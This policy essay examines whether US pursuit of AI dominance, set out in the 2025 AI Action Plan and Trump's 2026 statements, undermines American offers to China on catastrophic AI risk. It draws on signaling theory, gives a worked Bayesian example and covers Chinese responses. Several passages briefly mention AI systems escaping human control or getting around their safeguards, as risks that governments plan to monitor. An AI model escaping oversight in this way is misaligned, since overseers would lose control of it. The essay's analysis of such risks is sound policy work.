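# Can the United States Offer China Believable AI Risk Reduction While Seeking AI Dominance?

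## What the AI Action Plan means by dominance

Global dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) has been the declared policy of the United States since January 2025. The government's fullest account of the goal is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening quotation, President Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In 2026 his administration began talks with China on the dangers of AI. By late September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

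Chinese officials have to consider the American offer to reduce AI risk alongside the American goal of dominance, and how much the two conflict depends on what dominance means. It could mean having the best AI systems, the largest share of the world market, or the strongest AI-equipped military, or denying a rival advanced chips. The White House uses the word for all of these aims, though an agreement on AI risk would interfere with some much more than others.

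### The order and the plan

Trump set the goal three days after his inauguration, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Formally, then, dominance is a means to those ends. The order defines AI, using a definition from a statute, but does not define dominance. "Leadership" in the title and "global leader" in the first section seem to mean the same thing, and a charitable reader could take "dominance" as an emphatic way of saying "first place".

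The order immediately affected safety policy by directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked. Officials were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that was, or might be, inconsistent with the dominance policy. The instruction covered only measures under Biden's order, so it does not bar a later agreement with China. It does show that dominance took priority, because officials had to check safety measures against the dominance policy but did not have to check that policy's effects on safety.

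Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. Their introduction is a clear example of race framing, which presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins. They wrote that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it as it won the space race, and they called the plan a "roadmap to victory". The introduction does not name the opponent, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal and security website Lawfare, took it to be China. The plan's later chapters leave little doubt that she was right.

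The image of a race fits the policy poorly. The space race had a finish, but "sustain", in the order, and "maintain", in Trump's opening quotation, describe a condition without an end date. This matters to a rival, which could lose one race and enter the next but would stay behind under permanent dominance.

The AI Action Plan's most sweeping words arguably should not be given too much weight. "Unquestioned and unchallenged" comes from a presidential quotation at the front of the document and does not recur in the main part, which lists recommended actions for federal agencies. The White House later counted more than 90 of these actions, according to 1news.az's *Белый дом*, a Russian version of a White House fact sheet. The list is a better guide for a Chinese analyst who wants to know what Washington would do.

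The White House groups the list into three pillars, none of them devoted to risk. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the text of all three in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the first, "Accelerate AI Innovation", agencies cut regulation, support openly downloadable models, and speed up the use of AI in government and the armed forces. The second, "Build American AI Infrastructure", covers data centers, electricity and chip factories. The third, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", bears most directly on China. It includes exports to allies, resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies, tighter export controls, the testing of advanced models, and biosecurity.

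### Four aims under one word

The first aim is a lead in capability. The first pillar begins with the claim that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world." This mainly means frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies build at great expense. The White House also wants the country to remain the leading pioneer of new research paradigms and to lead in applying AI. A shorter official summary on the government's AI website, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, states that growth and jobs come from the uses of a technology.

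Whether an agreement conflicts with this aim depends largely on what it contains. The relevant kind is a carve-out, which covers only catastrophic risks and leaves competition free everywhere else. Catastrophic risks are dangers of mass harm, such as AI-aided biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, or an AI error in nuclear command. A promise to warn the other government of an accident does not reduce the American lead. A limit on how powerful a model may become, or a pause in training, would reduce it considerably, at least if American companies are closest to the limit. Exchanging test results falls in between, because a detailed report on what a model can do for a weapons maker also shows how capable the model is.

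The plan treats market share as the way to set standards. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", its signatories wrote, and they wanted American chips, models and applications to become "the gold standard for AI worldwide". On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Its purpose clause calls for the worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models" and ties this to "continued technological dominance".

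A carve-out is nearly irrelevant to the commercial half of this aim, because two governments can compete for customers in Southeast Asia and still warn each other about a runaway system. "Governance models" are harder to separate from safety cooperation. A common Chinese-American method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would itself be a piece of AI governance, and the United States would not be its only author. That creates a conflict on paper, though a narrow one that an administration could tolerate.

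The AI Action Plan says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep "its global military preeminence", while making sure that its use of AI is secure and reliable. It calls for a list of workflows to automate from the Defense Department's major operational and enabling functions. Once the department has automated a workflow successfully, it should strive to move it permanently to AI "as quickly as practicable". The plan does not mention nuclear command. An understanding with China on human control of nuclear weapons would in effect exempt nuclear command from this automation. That would restrict a very small part of the military aim, and probably a part that few American officers want to automate. A broader limit on military AI would be harder to reconcile with that aim, because "preeminence" depends on relative strength, and the White House wants regular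 intelligence comparisons of how fast the United States and its adversaries adopt AI.

Denial is the aim that points most directly at China. Its instrument is export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chip-making tools and remote computing to China. "Denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is, in the plan, a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security; the resource is advanced computing power. The measures are detailed:

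- The Commerce Department and others should explore location checks built into advanced chips, to make sure that the chips are not in "countries of concern".
- Commerce should work with the intelligence agencies to find out where chips leak through third countries.
- It should write new controls on the component parts of chip-making machines, since the existing ones cover mainly complete systems.
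- Allies should follow the American controls and not "backfill", that is, sell what American firms may not. If they do backfill, Washington should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American control to some goods made abroad with American technology.

The other three aims leave room for China to do well in absolute terms. Its companies could have excellent models that were slightly behind, or it could have a large home market or a modern army. Denial succeeds only to the extent that China has less, so it gives Chinese officials the most reason to doubt American motives. Yet it conflicts little with the terms of a limited agreement, because Washington could withhold every advanced chip and still keep a promise to report an incident. Capability is nearly the reverse case. Chinese officials might accept an American wish to build the best models as ordinary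 ambition, but a serious agreement on dangerous systems could require the United States to hold those models back.

### What the plan provides against danger

The introduction to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan includes the principle that the country must prevent the theft and misuse of its technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". All three pillars include provisions to that effect, and several of these deal with the same dangers that a carve-out would cover.

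The most important provision concerns the testing of frontier models. The White House expected the most powerful systems to pose new national security risks in the near future, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, to lead the testing. CAISI is to work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan does not require companies to submit models for testing or to hold back a model after a bad result.

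The AI Action Plan justifies the testing by arguing that, because the United States leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It concludes that the government needs to understand those risks for national defense. The same premise supports a conclusion that the plan does not draw. If Chinese models will soon have the dangerous abilities of American ones, then Americans have a stake in how well Chinese developers test and guard them.

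CAISI's other duties complicate its use as a go-between. Under the plan, it evaluates adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and malign foreign influence, compares their capabilities with American ones, and helps collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also examines Chinese models for alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". So if Washington sent its best technical experts to compare notes with Chinese counterparts on testing AI models for biological weapons risks, they would come from an agency whose job includes measuring China's progress. Such double roles are common enough in security policy and don't make cooperation impossible, but the Chinese side could reasonably ask where the information goes.

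The plan is firmer on biosecurity than on almost any other subject. AI could help someone make a harmful pathogen, and firms that make DNA to order are one place to stop that person. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify the customer, and the White House wants this enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. Government and industry would also build a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Because pathogens cross borders, the plan also calls for international adoption of these tools, which it proposes to pursue with "allies and partners".

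The AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposes a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to study interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its output), control (keeping a system within its limits) and robustness against deliberate attempts to mislead a system. This is the closest the plan comes to addressing loss of control, but its stated concern is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. According to the plan, understanding them better will let the country use them "to their fullest potential". The research might well reduce the risk of a system escaping human control, but the plan contains no description of that risk for an official to use in negotiations.

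The last of the four is incident response. Under the plan, the federal government should add AI to its playbooks for handling cyber emergencies, help develop standards and equipment for response teams, and encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities. The proposed center for sharing AI security threats, under the Department of Homeland Security, would serve "U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". These measures are all domestic. The incident channel of 2026 extends the same idea to a foreign government, a step the plan's signatories had not proposed.

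None of these provisions involves working with China. The plan has the government work with American companies and universities, allies, partners and "like-minded nations". China appears in it as a country that has built electricity supply faster than the United States, as a source of models to examine for propaganda, and as the home of companies that try to shape international rules. The section on those rules is titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists bodies including the United Nations, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications. The White House complained that too many of these bodies' efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies with an interest in facial recognition and surveillance standards. Under the plan, American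 diplomats should therefore advocate approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

That complaint is about surveillance and regulation, not pathogens or nuclear command. It also concerns multilateral bodies, so it doesn't apply to a direct arrangement between two governments. Neither document forbids talks with China, and the signatories seem neither to have planned for the offers of 2026 nor to have ruled them out. A Chinese negotiator would find no commitment to joint risk reduction in the American strategy, which weakens the offer, though this can be fixed.

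### The goal since July 2025

Trump has repeated the goal many times since, usually in blunter terms than his advisers chose. On September 13, 2026, just after leading AI executives called for a slower pace, he rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). He acknowledged that the authorities could put guardrails on the technology. Xi Jinping, China's leader, was due in Washington eleven days later. *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) reported that he was portraying AI as a critical race against China.

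Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22: "Whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins." Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* quotes the remark, along with his claim to lead China "by a lot" and his rejection of a "globalist scheme to control AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", which in the technical literature usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. A week later he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order applies to official correspondence, public statements and policy documents outside statutes, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, and the president's science adviser is to propose a federal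 definition. Until that definition exists, a foreign reader cannot be sure whether a race for super intelligence is the race of 2025 under another name or a race to build something that does not yet exist.

At the White House event on September 29, Trump went further than the plan, which aims for first place but leaves the runner-up's fate open. According to MK, he said there could be no second place, and that a participant either wins or loses. *இனி 'AI' அல்ல...'சூப்பர் இன்டலிஜென்ஸ்'*, a Tamil newspaper report in Maalaimalar, says he also firmly rejected developing the technology jointly with China or sharing it. Taken at face value, this leaves room for a channel for incident warnings, since a warning transfers no technology, but it would make it harder to share tools for securing or testing models.

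The two policies conflicted most clearly in November, when Trump spoke at the Asia-Pacific summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. He called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, which relied on Fox News, has "globalist" regulation in Ukrainian translation. Opposing robust regulation would rule out any enforceable agreement, while opposing globalist regulation would still allow a deal between Washington and Beijing. "Globalist" is the likelier version, given his wording at the United Nations and what he told Fox News that same week.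 According to Reuters' *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*, he said that both leaders wanted AI regulations for safety and would work together on reasonable rules.

Trump has also kept to the aim of denying China advanced chips. IBTimes UK's *'We Want to Protect Our Geniuses'* reported that on November 29 he repeated his opposition to letting China have Nvidia's advanced Blackwell AI chips. He put the American lead at ten years "because of that chip", in remarks that Anews' *Trump says Nvidias new chips could make its Blackwell AI chip obsolete* (2026) also carried. He gave no basis for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with the plan, whose signatories expected adversaries to match the dangerous abilities of American models in the near future. The difference matters for policy, because with a ten-year lead the United States would have little to fear from Chinese frontier models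 for some time and little reason to bargain over them. RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026) reported that on December 4 he called the chip the most powerful weapon in the world and said again that whoever wins the race for super intelligence wins.

As far as the public record shows, the plan was still in place at the end of 2026. In October the government's AI website, under the title *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented it as the president's strategy. The site's wording was softer in one place, saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would reap "economic and security benefits", where the plan has "economic and military benefits". The site also lists later executive orders that added to the plan, including orders on AI in science (November 2025), a national policy framework (December 2025), and "Advanced AI Innovation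 and Security" (June 2026). A White House fact sheet from September 2026, as reproduced by 1news.az, still cited the plan among the measures for winning the race. The menu on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from November, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities.

The Action Plan may get a successor. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the federal effort so that America leads in super intelligence, and to protect and improve the lives of Americans, according to Tabnak's *ترامپ یک کارگروه هوش مصنوعی ایجاد کرد*, an Iranian report of his post. The group has 120 days to present its results, or until about the beginning of February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement. Its tasks include planning for threats from advanced AI systems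 and reviewing how the government learns of breaches and of models that get around their safeguards, according to Lebanon 24's *البيت الأبيض يتحرك... فريق جديد لمواجهة مخاطر الذكاء الفائق*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. The tasks come with a warning against rules that would hamper innovation and competition. The group must also reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Axios's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

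## What makes an offer between rivals believable

In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins AI wins, and in the same month his government agreed with China to set up an incident channel. Chinese officials cannot observe the intentions behind either act. The offer of a channel might come from a government that wants to lead in AI and also fears a catastrophe, or from one that would use any Chinese restraint to pull further ahead. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with threats of war. Their basic answer is that an offer is evidence of good intentions only if a government with bad intentions would have been less likely to make it.

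### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker could make without giving anything up, whatever his intentions. An American official's statement that the United States does not want to hold China back is cheap talk, because a government that did want to hold China back would have good reason to say the same.

In the standard model, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a sender knows something and a receiver decides what to do after hearing the sender's message. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarizes their result as showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. The United States and China have opposed interests over advanced chips, but neither wants an engineered pandemic, so American statements about pathogens should carry more weight in Beijing than American statements about trade. Even on pathogens their interests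 do not match completely, because a false warning about a dangerous type of model might lead a Chinese company to halt useful work, which some Americans would welcome.

According to Trager, talk that would reveal nothing in a negotiation over one issue can be informative when there are several, because a government that stresses one issue weakens its claim to care about the others. If American negotiators say that pathogens matter more to them than surveillance standards, they can expect the Chinese side to ask for a concession on surveillance standards in return.

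Hostile words may be more informative than friendly ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which a threatened state can respond by arming, changing its alliances or striking first. These possible responses make threats risky, so even a purely verbal threat can change how others see the speaker's intentions. If this carries over to AI, Chinese officials have some reason to take Trump's talk of winning seriously, since it might push China to spend more on its own chips. A friendly statement carries no such risk. However, talk of winning may also be popular with American voters, in which case Trump might talk this way whatever he planned to do about China.

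### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a government without the stated intention would find too burdensome to perform, so performing it is evidence of the intention. The act must burden a government that means to cheat more than an honest one. If both can bear the burden equally easily, the act proves nothing, however large the burden is.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal believable. He can sink costs by using up resources in advance, such as by mobilizing troops. Or he can tie his hands, usually by making a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. One reason is that a leader with tied hands is punished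 only if he backs down, though the threat of punishment also makes backing down harder.

Fearon noted that this logic does not seem to work in every real case, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers a possible explanation. Mobilizing troops costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Government spending on AI may also bring benefits besides credibility. A large public laboratory for testing dangerous models would be expensive, but it would also teach the government what those models can do.

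Sinking costs and tying hands also address different concerns. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signaling, which reveals what a government already intends, from commitment, which changes what it will have reason to do later. China needs evidence of both present intentions and future incentives, because Trump might sincerely intend to keep an agreement and a successor might not. Money his administration has already spent would be evidence of his sincerity but would not restrain the successor.

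*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) extended the list to four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Whether the sender can avoid the cost | CSET's examples for AI |
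|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Reducible costs | Now | Partly, by keeping its word and recovering the cost | Investments in AI models whose workings people can interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No, if the commitment is firm | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
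| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in multilateral bodies |

Several of these examples would do little to persuade Beijing. The White House justified testing American models as a matter of national defense, so a government seeking only dominance would pay for the testing facilities too. Accounting for chips in American data centers would burden American companies, so it might show restraint. The AI Action Plan's location checks rely on related technology, but they apply to exported chips and burden foreign buyers, so they are not evidence of restraint.

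A tied-hands commitment depends on an audience that would punish a broken promise. Trump has told Americans that there is no second place in AI, and voters who agree would be unlikely to punish him for leaving an agreement with China. They might punish him for signing one, which would make his signature stronger evidence that he was serious. Chinese officials, as outsiders, would find it hard to judge which effect is larger.

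CSET itself is cautious about how well any of this works. Private companies drive AI innovation, and their interests may differ from their government's. Officials may misread a signal if they cannot assess the technology behind it. A government may also send contradictory signals at the same time, much as the United States is doing in 2026.

Quek's experiments also suggest that small gestures may achieve nothing. When the cost was sunk, paid in installments or due only if a promise was broken, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high-cost signal raised credibility. Reducible costs, which the sender can recover by following through, helped even when they were low. Participants in an experiment are not governments, so the result deserves limited weight. If it does apply to governments, a modest American gesture would be more persuasive when Washington could recover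 the cost only by keeping its word. For instance, it might pay into a joint biosecurity fund that returned the money after some years of compliance.

### Reassuring a rival

Leaders in Fearon's account want a rival to believe that they will fight. An American offer on AI risk has to convey an assurance instead, which is a promise not to exploit the other side's restraint. Assurances are harder to give in one respect. A leader who intends to fight loses little by committing himself to a threat he would carry out anyway, but one who intends to hold back still takes a risk by going first, because the other side may cheat.

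The political scientist Andrew Kydd made this risk the center of his theory, in which a state is trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd (2000) concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A trustworthy state has more to gain from cooperation, so it will accept more exposure. An untrustworthy state might make a small concession to lull its rival, but not one that left it seriously exposed. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe the signals that optimists hope for as "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending." For AI, no such signal may exist if both governments believe that a short delay could lose them a decisive lead.

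Kydd (2005), in *Trust and mistrust in international relations*, argues that when reassurance fails, states that mistrust each other enough may fight a preventive war, attacking now for fear that the other will attack later. Two states that both want only security can reach this point by each drawing a sensible conclusion from the other's preparations. But he thinks that in most spirals of hostility, at least one side really has the ambitions that the other suspects. On this view, a Chinese official who became more suspicious after reading the AI Action Plan might be wrong about American aims, but he would not be irrational.

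### A worked example

A small calculation shows how signals and assurances fit together. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what Chinese leaders think.

Suppose the United States is one of two types. The honest type would honor mutual restraint, while the type that seeks only dominance would exploit China's restraint. China thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it faces the honest type. If both types are equally likely to make an offer, the probability stays at 0.3 after China receives one.

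Now suppose that the offer would be expensive for a government seeking only dominance. The honest type makes it with probability 0.8 and the other type with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new probability that the United States is honest:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

For a given starting belief, China's belief after an offer depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the honest type made the offer only 40% of the time and the other type 10% of the time, the result would still be 0.63. Not making the offer would also give China evidence. In the original case, its belief would fall from 0.3 to about 0.1.

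Whether 0.63 is enough depends on what China can gain and lose. Suppose that each outcome has the following value to China:

- Both countries hold back: 3
- The United States holds back and China exploits it: 2
- Both compete: 1
- China holds back and the United States exploits it: 0

Let p be the probability that the United States is honest. China's expected payoff is 3p if it holds back and 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, if it competes. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above 0.5, so China should refuse the offer at 0.3 and accept it at 0.63. To raise p from 0.3 to above 0.5, an honest United States must be more than about 2.3 times as likely to make the offer as a dishonest one.

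These values assume that China prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the United States. If it instead preferred exploitation, and still preferred competing to being cheated, it would compete whatever it believed about Washington. Americans have the same doubt about China, and the same calculation applies to them.

The agreement can also change the payoffs. Suppose the two sides design it so that China gets 0.8 rather than 0 if the United States cheats. Holding back is then worth 3p + 0.8(1 − p) to China, which is more than competing is worth whenever p is above about 0.17. China's original belief of 0.3 is enough, so Washington does not need to send a costly signal.

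Merely choosing a smaller subject does not have this effect. If every value is a tenth of what it was (0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0), China should still hold back only if p is above 0.5. The threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what China loses by being cheated rather than competing, and G is what it gains from mutual restraint rather than exploiting the other side. Shrinking both in proportion leaves the threshold unchanged, while shrinking L alone lowers it, so China can hold back even when it is more suspicious.

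A carve-out that does nothing to weaken American dominance gives China little evidence about American aims, since the United States would offer it whatever those aims were. It can still work if it limits what each country loses when the other cheats. If the United States promised to warn China of a runaway AI system and then stayed silent, China would be roughly where it was without the promise, apart from whatever it had revealed in its own warnings. But if the two countries agreed to pause training and the United States secretly carried on, China could fall behind in a technology that both governments consider decisive.

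The agreements most likely to change China's mind about the United States are often the most dangerous for China to join. The United States could avoid this problem by taking a step that asks nothing of China at first, but it would then bear the risk itself, and a government that says it must win is unlikely to accept that.

An agreement that is easy to sign can still give China evidence of American honesty later. Suppose an American company loses control of a model in an embarrassing way, and an honest government would report it to Beijing with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.2. A report would then raise China's estimate of the probability that Washington is honest from 0.3 to 0.63, even if signing the agreement had not changed that estimate. A second such report would raise it to about 0.87, provided that the two decisions to report were independent.

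The example's least realistic assumption is that the United States is a single actor with a fixed character. The cabinet is divided over AI, and the balance between its factions could change after an agreement.

### The assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion*, Brown University political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) examines why strong states find it hard to make believable promises. American threats have a poor record, with estimated success rates of 18%, 29% and 31%. Pauly argues that many failed because the target did not believe that giving in would spare it the threatened punishment, whereas the usual explanation is that the threats were not credible or severe enough.

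He studies coercive assurance, the promise that goes with a threat: "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." He separates it from the broader reassurance "I mean you no harm", which a state engaged in coercion cannot honestly give. Under what he calls the assurance dilemma, the steps that make a threat more believable make this promise less believable. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the Watson Institute's notice of the article setting out his theory, gives the Iranian nuclear negotiations as his test case.

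The promise to reward compliance failed in Iraq. Under American pressure after the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but it did not fully disclose what it had done. Its leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to defy the United States.

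Pauly's theory applies most clearly to export controls, and only in part to the talks on AI risk, which are not coercion. The AI Action Plan does not offer to ease the controls if China handles AI more safely. If Chinese officials expect the controls to continue whatever they do, the controls give them reason to doubt American goodwill and no incentive to accept an agreement on catastrophic risk.

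Dominance makes a state's assurances harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that the credibility of assurances depends on power and on a reputation for restraint. Pauly argues that the stronger a state is, the less there is to stop it from hurting a country that has already complied. No other country could hold an "unquestioned and unchallenged" United States to its word. A reputation for restraint would help, but in survey experiments, Cebul and colleagues found that a record of breaking past bargains can weaken later assurances.

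Pauly identifies several reasons why a target might expect punishment anyway, and three of them transfer easily to AI.

Entangled demands can make an offer hard to believe, because a rival that meets one demand may still be punished over another. During the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up nuclear weapons to escape sanctions that apartheid would have brought on them regardless. The remedy is to attach each demand to its own penalty, as the Obama administration did when it negotiated over Iran's nuclear program separately from its missiles and its foreign policy. A carve-out would apply the same approach to AI, but this is probably harder because chip controls are meant to preserve a general lead, and no single Chinese concession would remove the reason for them.

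A target may also doubt that the other government controls the punishment. In 2017 Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether it would do something similar with chip restrictions. Pauly recommends that a government show that it can control actors who might spoil a deal, for instance by settling the limits of congressional oversight in advance.

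Finally, compliance may expose information that invites new demands. A Chinese report that a model had escaped its safeguards would also reveal the model's capabilities to American intelligence. In the Libyan case, Washington and London showed Muammar Qaddafi how much they already knew, so that he would have less to lose by confessing. The closest equivalent for an incident channel would be a non-use pledge, a promise not to use information from the channel for sanctions, export controls or commercial gain.

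Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later American and British airpower helped to overthrow him. Pauly thinks the assurances were still critical to the deal, since Qaddafi needed only enough confidence to take the risk. That is consistent with the worked example, in which China can accept an offer while thinking the United States will probably cheat. But Qaddafi lost everything when his bet failed, and an agreement on AI would have to leave China with a much smaller loss if the United States cheated.

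### Three questions to ask of an offer

The theory gives China three questions to ask about any American offer on AI risk:

1. **Would a government seeking only dominance make this offer too?** If it would, the offer is not evidence about American aims, although it may still be worth accepting.
2. **Can China observe that the United States keeps it?** A promise that nobody can check cannot build trust by being kept. Inspection has its own cost where it exposes secrets, a problem that Jane Vaynman, Tristan Volpe and Andrew Coe have studied in arms control.
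3. **What does China lose if the United States breaks it?** The smaller the loss, compared with the gain from mutual restraint, the less China needs to trust the United States before it agrees.

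## The case that the dominance goal defeats any offer

A government that wanted only AI dominance might offer to reduce AI risk more readily than one that feared a catastrophe. Some Chinese commentators think, and Chinese officials hint, that US policy, including talk of AI safety, is containment, meant to hold back China's development. According to this argument, a state that seeks unchallenged superiority gains whenever its rival slows down, even if it gets no faster itself. A safety proposal can slow the rival, for instance by capping the computing power it uses or delaying its next model. Beijing should therefore read an American safety proposal as containment.

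This claim is stronger than saying that an offer gives China no evidence of American honesty. In the worked example above, both types of government were equally likely to make the offer, so it left China's estimate of American honesty at 0.3. Suppose instead that a government seeking only dominance makes the offer with probability 0.4 and an honest one with probability 0.2. China's estimate then falls to about 0.18, so even a sincere offer would make Chinese officials more suspicious.

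### The argument in Chinese sources

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) came out on July 26, days after the White House published the American plan. It describes AI as an "international public good" and never names the United States, but several of its thirteen points conflict with American aims. The American plan calls for countering Chinese influence in the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union, while the Chinese plan calls for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and lists the Telecommunication Union among the bodies that should help set standards. The American plan also calls for tighter export controls, while the Chinese plan aims to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

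Their tenth point concerns safety, and much of it would fit into a carve-out, including risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and an emergency response to them. On paper, Chinese officials had endorsed this kind of cooperation a year before Washington offered any. But they put it in the same package as access to technology. From their point of view, a government that offers safety cooperation while tightening chip controls is withholding the part China wants most.

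Premier Li Qiang argued for access that day at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. "If we engage in technological monopoly, controls and restrictions," he said, according to TechCentral, AI would become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He too avoided naming the United States, but the Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that he listed the short supply of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent among the challenges. He also asked how to balance development with security, according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025) for DW. A year later, Chinese ministries issued a plan for international cooperation that included better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

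Li complained about technology controls but did not count safety proposals among them. Chinese commentators linked the two in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Amodei's essay also urged Washington to deny China powerful chips and chip-making machines, act against smuggling, and curb the remote use of data centers outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

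Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, responded on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese report, the first phrase is closer to "spreading threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" suggests that he thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated, but "threat narratives" could just as well mean stories about China as a threat. The question he was answering did mention Amodei's claim that Chinese AI endangered US national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

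His remarks the next day support the second reading. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and pointed to the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the framework's drafters want officials to monitor whether the technology could escape human control. Guo also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He seems to have accepted the danger and objected to Americans setting the terms. He was also answering company executives, so he was not rejecting any offer from the US government.

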